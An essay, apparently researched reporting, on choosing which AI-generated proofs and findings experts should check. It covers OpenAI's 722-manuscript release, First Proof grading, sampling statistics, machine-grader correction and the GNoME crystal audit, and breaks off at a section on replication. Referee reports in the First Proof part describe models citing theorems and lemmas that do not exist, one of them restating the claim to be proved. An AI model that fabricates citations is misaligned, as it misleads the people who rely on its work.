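# Choosing which machine-produced results people study in depth

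## More results than people can read

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, data analyses and whole research papers faster than specialists can read them. People glance at most of this output at best, so somebody has to decide which small part to study closely. Tax authorities and financial auditors have long faced the same problem, since they cannot examine every return or trace every invoice. The problem is newer in research because at least one human author had usually worked through each result.

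### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI placed 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public repository, all produced by an unreleased internal model. OpenAI sorted them into 372 "result families", each of which can include a principal result along with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By the tally of Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. The average result took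 the equivalent of three hours of thinking time on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer price, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000.

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error was in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals on 29 November, but it relies on October reporting and may miss later corrections. Accounts also differ on who found the errors. Fakti's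 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts.

People noticed faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. The true share with faults could be higher, because this figure leaves out any errors in manuscripts that no expert has worked through. About 42 percent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the manuscripts to turn out right or repairable. He also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the majority that have no such check.

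Even deciding which manuscripts to open took work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his own speciality and found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI supplied a guide of about forty pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the list of abstracts overwhelming. On 26 October OpenAI announced results on three more long-standing problems. One of the proofs runs to 1,147 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct.

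### What a close reading costs

The best figures on how much work checking takes come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not published, then study the answers. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

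*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how referees judged the second round. Four AI systems each received ten problems and together returned 39 of the 40 possible solutions, because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. The people who wrote the problems suggested experts in the relevant fields, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, thirty in all, who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or unacceptable. An editorial board then settled on one verdict per solution.

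Thirty people working for two days makes sixty expert days, or about a day and a half per solution. This was quick for the field, where peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. The four organisers had to pay their graders for what one of them, Lauren Williams, called "a painful, thankless task".

At the same rate, October's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert days. That is probably a low estimate, because First Proof capped solutions at twelve pages, while the manuscript on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, one of the most prominent in the release, is 199 pages long. Each manuscript also needs a referee from the right field, since someone who can judge a proof in metric geometry may be unable to judge one on von Neumann algebras.

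Referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that does not contain the result. On a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro immediately deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement that the model had to prove. All three referees caught this. On a problem in probability, two systems based their proofs on lemmas (auxiliary theorems) that do not appear in the sources they cited. One lemma was false, and showing this took an explicit counterexample. A slightly weaker form of the other would imply a conjecture that nobody has proved.

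Bad writing, however, did not reliably indicate bad mathematics. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Mohammed Abouzaid, another of the organisers, and colleagues mention a correct solution so pedantic that referees struggled to follow its reasoning. Abouzaid counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings of the round.

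Producing the proofs has become cheaper. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered the ten problems for $117. In the third round, in October, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra answered ten new problems for $36 and got seven right, according to First Proof (2026). The strongest entrant, a university-built system that calls Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888, but a third of its answers scored below zero for exposition. Grading again took thirty reviewers two days.

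The strain on reviewers extends beyond mathematics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received close to 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference, more than twice as many as the year before. These papers list human authors, however much AI helped them, but experts still have to read the papers, and the time they have for reading has not doubled.

### Terms, and a worked example

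Suppose a model produces 1,000 theorems, each with a proof. A *finding* is one claim together with the argument or data that supports it, so each theorem with its proof is a finding. In an experimental science, a finding would be a result and the measurements behind it. *Deep study* means that an expert works through a finding closely enough to judge each step, as the First Proof referees did. Skimming or reading a summary does not count. If a team has time for 100 deep studies, the other 900 findings are its *unread remainder*, and the rule it uses to choose the 100 is its *triage*.

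Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 findings are wrong. The *error rate*, the share of a stated collection that is wrong, is then 5 percent. This rate depends on what counts as wrong. First Proof told its referees to ask whether a mathematician in the field could repair a gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the repair. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions and passed. Scientific American calls this threshold "somewhat murky", and moving it changes the error rate. Under a lenient rule, the only known errors are the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, while a strict rule might add many of the 14 that OpenAI revised.

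Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong findings misapply the same lemma and the other 20 contain unrelated slips. The 30 form an *error class*, a group of errors with one common cause. The model's misreading of the lemma is a *systematic error* because it affects many findings in the same way, so it doesn't average out as independent slips tend to. OpenAI's three withdrawn results were a small error class of this kind, since a single sign error invalidated all three.

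The *sampling frame* is the full list of findings from which a sample comes, which in the example is the list of 1,000. Real frames are harder to obtain. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that when AI is tried on open problems, "successes are announced and failures are not", and Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that the announced solutions amount to a numerator without a denominator. To supply the denominator, they fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance and reported how each AI model did on all of them; the best solved 3 percent. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but it has not published the ones its model failed to solve, although Sutherland has asked it to. Anyone who draws manuscripts at random from the repository can therefore learn about the repository, but much less about how often the model goes wrong across everything it attempts.

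### Measuring errors and finding them

People who call for more checking often don't distinguish between finding out how much of the output is wrong and catching wrong findings before somebody relies on them. A reading plan that suits one aim can do badly at the other.

If the team in the example chooses its 100 findings by *uniform random sampling*, in which every finding on the list has the same chance of selection, it should find about five wrong ones, give or take two, and can report that roughly 5 percent of the whole list is wrong. This method is quite good for estimating the error rate but poor for finding the errors, because some 45 wrong findings remain among those the team did not read.

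Suppose instead that the team suspects the lemma and spends its time on the 100 findings that use it. It catches all 30 misapplications, about six times as many errors as the random sample caught. But 30 percent of the findings it read were wrong, and if it took that as the error rate for the whole collection, it would overstate the rate sixfold. It also learns nothing about the 20 slips elsewhere.

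A small amount of reading can serve both aims. Of the five wrong findings in the random sample, about three will misapply the lemma. An alert reader may notice the repetition and search the other 900 findings for the same lemma, which takes far less effort than studying them all. Studying 100 findings in depth could therefore lead the team to nearly all of the 30. This requires a large enough sample. A team with time for 100 readings has a 96 percent chance of reading at least one of the 30, while a team with time for 20 has only a 46 percent chance. The errors must also share a recognisable cause. If all 50 were unrelated, the team would correct five and have no lead on the rest.

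### Five views and four questions

Views on how to spend the reading time fall into five groups, most of them with a long history outside AI.

- Read at random, because only a sample that nobody steered supports an honest estimate for the unread remainder. Survey statisticians hold this view, and so do tax authorities when they audit a random sample of returns to learn how much tax goes unpaid.
- Read where an error would cost most, as financial auditors do when they concentrate on the accounts in which a misstatement would do the most harm.
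- Read what is surprising. Drug regulators work on this principle when they search reports of side effects for combinations of drug and reaction that turn up more often than expected.
- Let a machine read first and send people what it flags or cannot settle. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, leaned this way when he told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced its Lean-verified manuscripts first.
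- Read what there is most to understand, and treat error-catching as secondary. Many mathematicians are drawn to this view, and Abouzaid and colleagues come close to it when they rank the discovery of good conjectures, concepts and frameworks at least as high as proving things.

These views rest partly on different values, and evidence can't settle how much understanding is worth compared with catching a mistake. They also rest on four questions of fact, one of which is whether errors cluster. If errors mostly share causes, studying one result in depth can expose dozens of bad findings, so it matters less which of the affected results someone studies. If errors are mostly isolated, people have to find each one separately, and there is a stronger case for studying the results where an error would do the most damage. Errors could spread in at least one way in the October release, because its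 proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Researchers have drawn samples from the scientific literature and checked them, sometimes at great expense. The case for choosing results to read at random is strong if those checks showed something dependable about the papers left out, and weaker if they mostly led to arguments about whether the sample was fair or the check was sound.

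Rivals, users of a result and curious readers also do a good deal of unassigned checking, and they find errors. If they reliably catch the errors in prominent findings, experts with limited time might do more good by checking obscure ones. It therefore matters who spotted the sign error in October, and the conflicting accounts are a nuisance.

Targeted reading may not stay accurate without some random reading beside it. Selection by potential harm, by surprise or by machine screening relies, openly or not, on a *risk score*, a number that predicts how likely a finding is to be wrong, how much harm an error in it would do, or both. People usually build and correct these scores from errors they have already found. If they then read only findings with high scores, they will keep finding the kinds of error the score already predicts. In the example, a team that reads only proofs using the suspect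 lemma would keep finding misapplications of it for as long as the model made them, and would never record the 20 other wrong findings.

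## The case for random sampling

Suppose a team can study 300 findings from a collection of 100,000. If it picks the 300 at random, they differ from the other 99,700 only by chance, and the team can use probability theory to calculate how large that difference is likely to be. A team that picks the most famous or most suspicious findings can report on those but has to guess about the rest.

Random selection also requires no theory of where errors lie, whereas someone looking for a misused lemma must first think of that lemma. A random sample tends to contain each kind of error in about its true proportion, including kinds nobody has thought of, though it will usually miss very rare ones. Because neither the producer nor a critic chose the cases, neither can easily accuse the other of picking cases that favor their side.

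Findings can have different chances of being selected, as long as every chance is known and above zero. For example, a team could make long proofs twice as likely to be selected as short ones and then count each long proof half as much in its estimate. The calculations below assume equal chances because they keep the arithmetic simple.

### What a clean sample supports

Say that a share p of the collection is wrong and the team draws n findings. Each draw lands on a sound finding with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore

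1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of the collection is wrong, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen results has a 63 percent chance of encountering at least one error, and someone who reads 300 has a 95 percent chance. If only 0.1 percent is wrong, the chance with 300 results is about one in four.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when the readers find no errors. The team solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the error rate at which a sample of n readings would come up clean only 5 percent of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean readings, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the collection is wrong. A limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean readings.

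The "95 percent" means that if the true rate were above the 1 percent limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would come back clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1 percent, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before sampling.

The rule comes from medicine. J. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", and Eypasch and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in 1995 in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred". Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 50 such operations without a complication can rule out, at this level of confidence, only a complication rate above about 6 percent. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples larger than 30, because the approximation is poor below that.

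These samples take a lot of expert time when the findings are hard to read. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each solution. At that rate, 300 readings would take about 460 expert days, and 3,000 would take about 4,600.

A team may also want a separate limit for each field, but averaging those limits can make the limit for the whole collection too high. Suppose there are ten fields of equal size, with 30 clean readings in each. The rule gives each field a limit of about 10 percent, so the average is also 10 percent, although the 300 clean readings together support a limit of 1 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of the rule: when analysts combine several such limits, the result is more pessimistic than the 5 percent level they meant to use. Pooling the readings before computing the limit avoids this problem. If the team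 needs a 1 percent limit for every field, it has to read 300 findings in each.

### When the readers find errors

A sample that contains errors calls for an *exact binomial limit*, which extends the same reasoning. Suppose the readers find two errors in 300. The upper limit is now the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain two errors or fewer only 5 percent of the time. The team adds the probabilities of no errors, one error and two errors, and solves

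(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 + 44,850p²(1 − p)^298 = 0.05,

where 44,850 is the number of ways to choose two findings from 300. The answer is about 2.1 percent. With one error the limit would be about 1.6 percent. So two errors double the limit, even though the best single estimate of the rate is only two in 300, or 0.7 percent.

Correcting the two errors does not bring the limit back to 1 percent, because the sample is still evidence that there are more errors among the unread findings. The team also cannot keep reading until the limit looks good and then stop, because the calculation is valid only if the team fixed the number of readings in advance.

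A team that also wants a lower limit can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. In the previous section's example, the team found five errors in 100 randomly chosen results. The exact limits for the error rate are 1.6 and 11.3 percent, so "roughly 5 percent" is a loose estimate. The limits would be slightly closer together if the team accounted for having read a tenth of the whole list.

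### Why the size of the collection hardly matters

This last adjustment, the correction for a finite collection, is usually small. The binomial formula assumes an endless supply of findings. In a real collection, each sound finding the readers remove makes an error slightly more likely on the next draw, so they need somewhat fewer error-free readings to establish a given upper limit on the error rate. The table shows how many they need to rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

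| Findings in the collection | Clean readings needed | Wrong findings at a 1 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 299 | 100,000 |

Between the second row and the last, the collection grows a thousandfold and the sample grows by five. This should reassure anyone who fears that machine output will outpace human readers, because even if the output doubles every few months, estimating its error rate to a given precision takes the same amount of work.

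The right-hand column is less reassuring, because a limit of 1 percent allows 1,000 wrong findings in a collection of 100,000 but 100,000 in a collection of ten million. To keep the number at 1,000 in the larger collection, the team would have to lower the limit to 0.01 percent. That would take about 30,000 clean readings, or about 46,000 expert days at First Proof's rate. How much this matters depends on how people use the findings. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's output in general needs the error rate, but it is little help to someone about to build on one particular theorem.

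### Conditions that the arithmetic takes for granted

The formulas hold only if the sampling frame is complete. OpenAI's October repository is incomplete because it omits the model's failures. The frame must also list the right units. A result family with ten manuscripts would be ten times as likely to enter a sample of manuscripts as a family with one. Two teams could therefore both do the work properly and report different error rates if one sampled manuscripts and the other sampled families.

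The producer must not be able to foresee the selection. If a company knew which 300 manuscripts the referees would open, it could recheck those and leave the others alone, and the sample would then look better than the remainder. A reasonable procedure is to freeze the list first and draw the numbers afterwards from a source that nobody controls, such as a public lottery. (The threat of a random check may also make producers more careful, but the estimate doesn't depend on that.)

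Referees have to study every finding they draw. A tired referee might well swap a proof that takes hours to decipher for an easier one. Suppose 270 of 300 proofs are sound and the referees give up on the other 30. If the team drops those 30, its upper limit on the error rate is about 1.1 percent. If it allows for the possibility that all 30 are wrong, the limit is about 13 percent.

Finally, the readers must be able to recognise errors. If they catch only 60 percent of them, 300 clean readings are equivalent to 180, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. Getting back to 1 percent takes 500 clean readings. The team can estimate the catch rate by mixing in proofs with known faults, or by having two people read the same findings and comparing what each one missed.

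Two readers who each independently catch 60 percent of errors will together catch 84 percent. But if a team has time for 600 readings, it gets a tighter upper limit on the error rate by having one person read each of 600 findings (about 0.8 percent) than by having two people read each of 300 (about 1.2 percent). Double reading is useful mainly on a subset, to measure the catch rate. In practice, readers also tend to miss the same errors. If nobody in the field can recognise a certain kind of mistake, the catch rate for it is zero, and no number of clean readings can show how common it is.

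### Correcting a machine's labels with a human sample

A machine can grade every finding in a collection for far less than it costs to have people read a few hundred. But the grader makes mistakes, so if it flags 12 percent of the findings as wrong, the true figure might be 6 percent or 20 percent. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for using such labels without assuming they are accurate. People label a random sample, then use the difference between their labels and the machine's to correct the machine's figure for the whole collection.

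The method estimates an error rate with one subtraction. Suppose the grader flags 12,000 findings in a collection of 100,000, or 12 percent. In a random sample of 300, the grader flags 36, but human experts find that 30 of the 300 are wrong. The grader's count is therefore too high by 6 in 300, or 2 percentage points, and subtracting this from 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 10 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the subtracted quantity the *rectifier*.

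The gain in precision is a reduction in variance, which measures how far an estimate tends to scatter from one sample to another. With n human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. With the grader's help, it is roughly the variance of the disagreements between grader and human, divided by n. A second term, for chance variation in the machine-labelled set, is negligible when that set is very large.

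Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent and a grader is right 95 percent of the time, with its mistakes balanced: it flags a sound finding in 2.5 percent of all cases and passes a wrong one in another 2.5 percent. With human labels alone, the variance per label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The disagreements between grader and human are +1 or −1 on 5 percent of findings and zero on the rest, so their variance is 0.05. Since 0.09/0.05 is 1.8, 300 human labels combined with the grader are as precise as about 540 human labels alone. The margin of error with 300 labels shrinks from 3.4 percentage points to 2.5.

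A grader that is right 95 percent of the time can still miss a quarter of the errors. In this example, 10 of every 100 findings are wrong, and the grader passes 2.5 of them. It would be poor at screening out wrong findings, yet it nearly doubles the value of the human labels.

The benefit shrinks when errors are rare. Suppose only 1 percent of findings are wrong, and the grader still misses a quarter of the errors and is right 95 percent of the time overall. Nearly all its mistakes are now false alarms, which add so much noise that combining its labels with 300 human labels gives an estimate only as precise as about 60 human labels would give alone. The team would do better to ignore the machine. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness with a tuned version of the method that weights the machine labels by how well they track the human ones. With the best weight, the estimate is as precise as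 one from about 330 human labels in the rare-error case and about 630 in the earlier one. The grader then no longer makes the estimate worse, but it helps very little when a collection is nearly free of errors. The usual intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which is shaky when a sample contains only two or three errors. Exact limits based on the human sample are then safer.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real scientific data. In one test, they took over 1.3 million galaxy images that volunteers had already labelled, hid most of the labels, and had a computer-vision model predict them. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the model's help and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, the reduction was smaller, from 900 labels to 764. In every application they tried, the interval computed from machine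 labels alone missed the true value. They acknowledge that the basic estimator is an old one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

Work since 2025 has mostly applied these corrections to language models that grade the output of other language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared corrected and uncorrected estimates on data that humans had fully labeled. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95 percent of trials. The uncorrected intervals never contained it for some graders and nearly always did for others, whose biases happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it in close to 95 percent of trials in every setting, using human labels on a random tenth of the data.

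Planning a study has also become easier. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs when it already has a pool of machine labels. These reduce to the classical formulas when the machine labels are useless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a machine grader with a human calibration set beats human labels alone only in some ranges of accuracy, and works out which ones. Graders may also be good in one area and bad in another, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for separate error rates in different parts of a collection. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers cases where people label small pieces but the study measures something about the larger whole. A similar mismatch would arise if referees marked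 single steps and the team wanted the share of proofs that fail.

Correcting an automated grader still requires a random sample labeled by people, and it adds other conditions. The grader must not have been trained on the same findings that the team uses to correct it. Otherwise it will look more accurate on those findings than it is elsewhere, and the confidence intervals will be too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction may not hold equally well for two different models. So when a company replaces the system that writes the proofs, referees will probably have to label a new sample, even if the grader stays the same.

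### A spot-check of 384,870 crystals

Chemists have tried something close to a random spot-check on a very large body of machine output. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its deep-learning system for proposing crystals, had found 2.2 million new ones. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, described 380,000 of them as stable, meaning that, by calculation, they would not break down into other compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then went through some of the entries by hand. They made two selections, which they describe in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024).

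They began by reading the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an online archive with fuller details of some of the compounds, looking for obvious faults. Because that search was selective, they then picked ten compounds at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures.

The first selection revealed a recurring fault, in which GNoME listed ordinary compounds with mixed atoms as new, less symmetrical crystals. GNoME's calculations in effect describe matter at absolute zero and leave out the tendency towards disorder at the temperatures where chemists make things, so they assign each element its own position. In a real crystal, elements as chemically alike as terbium and samarium would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. The entry TbSmSeO₂ looks like a new structure, but with these two metals mixed it would match a known compound of lanthanum, selenium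 and oxygen.

After seeing the fault in individual entries, Cheetham and Seshadri looked for signs of it across the whole list by counting. The four most common symmetry types in the GNoME list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they cover about 34 percent of the entries. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard record of crystals that people have made, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it covers about 1 percent. They also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Experts were needed to decide what to count, but the counting required no further close reading.

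All ten randomly selected compounds matched a structure already in the database of known crystals, usually one with higher symmetry. Ten is too few for the rule of three, but the limit can be calculated exactly. If a share s of the list had known structures, the probability that all ten would match is s^10, which is 5 percent when s is 74 percent. The ten readings therefore support the claim that at least 74 percent of the list repeats known structures. Up to 26 percent, or about 100,000 entries, could still be structurally new. Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" but expected the list to contain some, which is about as strong a conclusion as ten readings can support. The 250 entries can't be used to calculate a similar limit because nobody drew them at random.

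Whether a known structure counts as an error is open to dispute. DeepMind told 404 Media in 2024 that it stood by all its claims and that placing different elements in known structures was part of the design. Cheetham and Seshadri found the proposed compositions credible overall and the underlying approach sound. They objected mainly to DeepMind's phrase "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Their sample is therefore stronger evidence about whether the compounds are novel than about whether they could exist.

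Later work supports them on the mixing of atoms. According to a 2025 news feature in Nature, the chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on measured crystal structures, and it predicted that 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead scientist on GNoME, accepts that many of them probably will be. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) checked whether the figure was high only because GNoME has many compounds of four or five elements, which mix more readily. Among three-element compounds, the model still predicted disorder in 59 to 65 percent of GNoME's entries, compared with 35 to 39 percent in Alexandria, a rival database.

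A different automatic test gives a much smaller number. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) searched the records of known crystals for disordered parents of GNoME structures and found a match for only 0.73 percent of them. The paper describes this as a lower bound, because the search can count only parents already recorded, and manual inspection linked many more structures to disordered parents. Both 80 percent and 0.73 percent come from machine labels that nobody has corrected using a random sample checked by people, and the gap between them is a good reason not to quote either one alone.

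Making the compounds would be a more direct test. A DeepMind spokesperson told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of them. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared the GNoME list with the database of known crystals and reported seventeen recent syntheses. The two counts presumably come from different comparisons. Neither gives a success rate, because chemists choose what to make for their own reasons and rarely publish failed attempts.

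In the best recent synthesis test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together in an electric arc. The predictions came from three databases other than GNoME. Most of the compounds did not form as predicted, and four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported. The researchers chose compounds that suited their furnace, so the result does not apply to the databases as a whole. The earlier tests they review show how much the choice of compounds matters. One group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single well-understood chemical family, and another made none of 15 sulfides and selenides.

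They also found that readers make mistakes. Only a later, more thorough literature search showed them that other chemists had already made three of their 34 target compounds. Scorers can disagree even over the same samples. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, first reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Its team later revised the count to 36 of 57 and explained that it had counted partly disordered versions as successes. Outside chemists who re-examined the measurements concluded that none of the compounds was new.

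*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined a public set of 5,000 GNoME structures and found that none of their chemical formulas appeared in its experimental reference set. It warns against generalizing this result to GNoME's whole output, because DeepMind selected the 5,000 by a rule it has not fully described, and recommends judging the system from a random sample instead. About 230 compounds drawn at random from the full list would be enough to estimate the share that are disordered to within 5 percentage points, if chemists could make them all. They could not, because some contain elements that exist only in traces and others have no known recipe. When a compound fails to form, the chemists may also have used the wrong recipe.

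## The case for reading where an error would cost most

A uniform random sample consists mostly of findings that people will hardly use. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 findings, and other researchers will rely heavily on 100 of them and very little on the rest. A team that has time to study 200 findings in depth and picks them at random will read, on average, two of the important 100. The team will learn a fair amount about the error rate, but researchers will still rely on about 98 important findings that nobody has checked.

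### Expected loss

The *expected loss* from a finding is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the damage an error in it would do. Damage can be measured in money, wasted working days or patients harmed, as long as the unit is the same for every finding. A finding with a 2 percent chance of error and potential damage of 1,000 has an expected loss of 20. One with a 20 percent chance of error and potential damage of 10 has an expected loss of 2, so the first finding is more worth reading closely, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

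Suppose an error in any of the 100 important findings in the collection of 10,000 does 100 units of damage, and an error in any other finding does one. Suppose 5 percent of the important findings and 2 percent of the others are wrong. The expected damage is then 100 × 0.05 × 100 = 500 units from the important findings and 9,900 × 0.02 × 1 = 198 units from the rest, so 1 percent of the findings accounts for 72 percent of the expected damage. If readers catch every error in what they read, reading 200 findings at random prevents about 14 units of damage, while reading all 100 important findings and 100 of the others prevents about 502.

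Most of that gap comes from assuming that damage is concentrated in a few findings. If every error did the same harm, the second plan would catch about seven errors and the random sample about four.

### Which findings are worth checking

Checking takes time, so some findings with a positive expected loss are still not worth a reading. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out where the line falls. In his economic model, a reader gains V by using a correct result and loses D by using a wrong one. Checking costs c and always reveals whether the result is right. If ρ is the chance that a paper is right, the reader's three options have these average payoffs:

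- ignoring the paper: 0
- trusting it without a check: ρV − (1 − ρ)D
- checking it and using it only if it is right: ρV − c

Checking a paper is better than ignoring it when ρV > c, or equivalently ρ > c/V. Checking is better than trusting when the expected loss (1 − ρ)D is greater than c, or equivalently ρ < 1 − c/D. Readers therefore check only the papers with ρ between these two limits, ignoring those below and trusting those above.

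If V = 1 and D = 2, trusting a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good. When the effort of checking, c, is 0.2, checking is the best choice for papers whose probability of being right is in the band from 0.2 to 0.9. With a paper that has a 60 percent chance of being right, a reader loses 0.2 on average by trusting it and gains 0.4 by checking it. At 95 percent, the reader gains 0.85 by trusting and only 0.75 by checking. When c rises to 0.5, the band shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75, and it closes when c reaches VD/(V + D), here 2/3. Above that value, readers check nothing, trust papers with more than a two-in-three chance of being right, and ignore the others.

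Kuhle shows how to allow for the errors that real checks miss. If readers catch only 60 percent of errors, the band at a cost of 0.2 runs from about 0.56 to 0.83. The lower limit moves most, because a doubtful paper that passes a weak check may well still be wrong.

Kuhle gives every paper the same V and D and varies only ρ, which he treats as the author's reputation. Reputation can't sort findings that all come from one AI model, but the same comparison of payoffs works if the stakes vary instead. Suppose a random sample suggests that the model is right 95 percent of the time, and checking a finding lowers the reader's payoff by 0.2. A finding with D = 2 has an expected loss of 0.1, so the reader should use it without checking. Once D is above 4, the expected loss exceeds 0.2 and the check is worthwhile. A reader who chooses what to check by the stakes still needs an estimate of the error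 rate, and a random sample is the obvious way to get one.

### What cheaper writing does to checking

In Kuhle's model, the cost of a check, c, depends on what else readers could do with their attention. Authors benefit somewhat from every paper, even an unread one, because employers count publications. When the cost of writing falls, they write more, but the field's total attention stays the same. More papers then compete for each hour of checking, so c rises and the band narrows from both sides, as readers skip more authors with weak reputations and leave more authors with strong ones unchecked. As the cost of writing approaches zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number checked stays constant, so the share checked falls towards zero.

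With Kuhle's illustrative numbers, readers at first check authors whose reputations lie between about 0.35 and 0.82. If the cost of writing halves and nothing else changes, this range narrows to between 0.51 and 0.74. If the attention needed for each check also falls to a quarter of its original level, readers check every paper. In general, if total attention is fixed, the range widens only when the attention needed per check falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing.

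First Proof's results suggest that mathematics is far from meeting this condition. Between its second and third rounds, which used different problems, the price of an OpenAI model's ten answers fell by about 69 percent, while grading took as long as before. Automated checking might reduce the human work, but Kuhle also finds that AI summaries and AI reviewers can repeat the errors of the AI that wrote the papers.

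Kuhle did not fit the model to data, but he cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. Twenty-three percent recommended rejection when only the laureate's name appeared, 48 percent when the paper was anonymous, and 65 percent when only the junior author's name appeared. This is good evidence that reputation sways people who review a paper, but weaker evidence for the model's main claim, which is about whether they check it at all.

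### Choosing which experiments to repeat

Psychologists have tried to turn similar reasoning into a procedure. After several well-known findings in their field failed to hold up, they began to ask which studies most needed *replication*, which means running a study again with the same methods. Money for replication is limited. In 2016 the Dutch science funder NWO set aside €3 million for it, and could support only about a tenth of the proposals it received each year.

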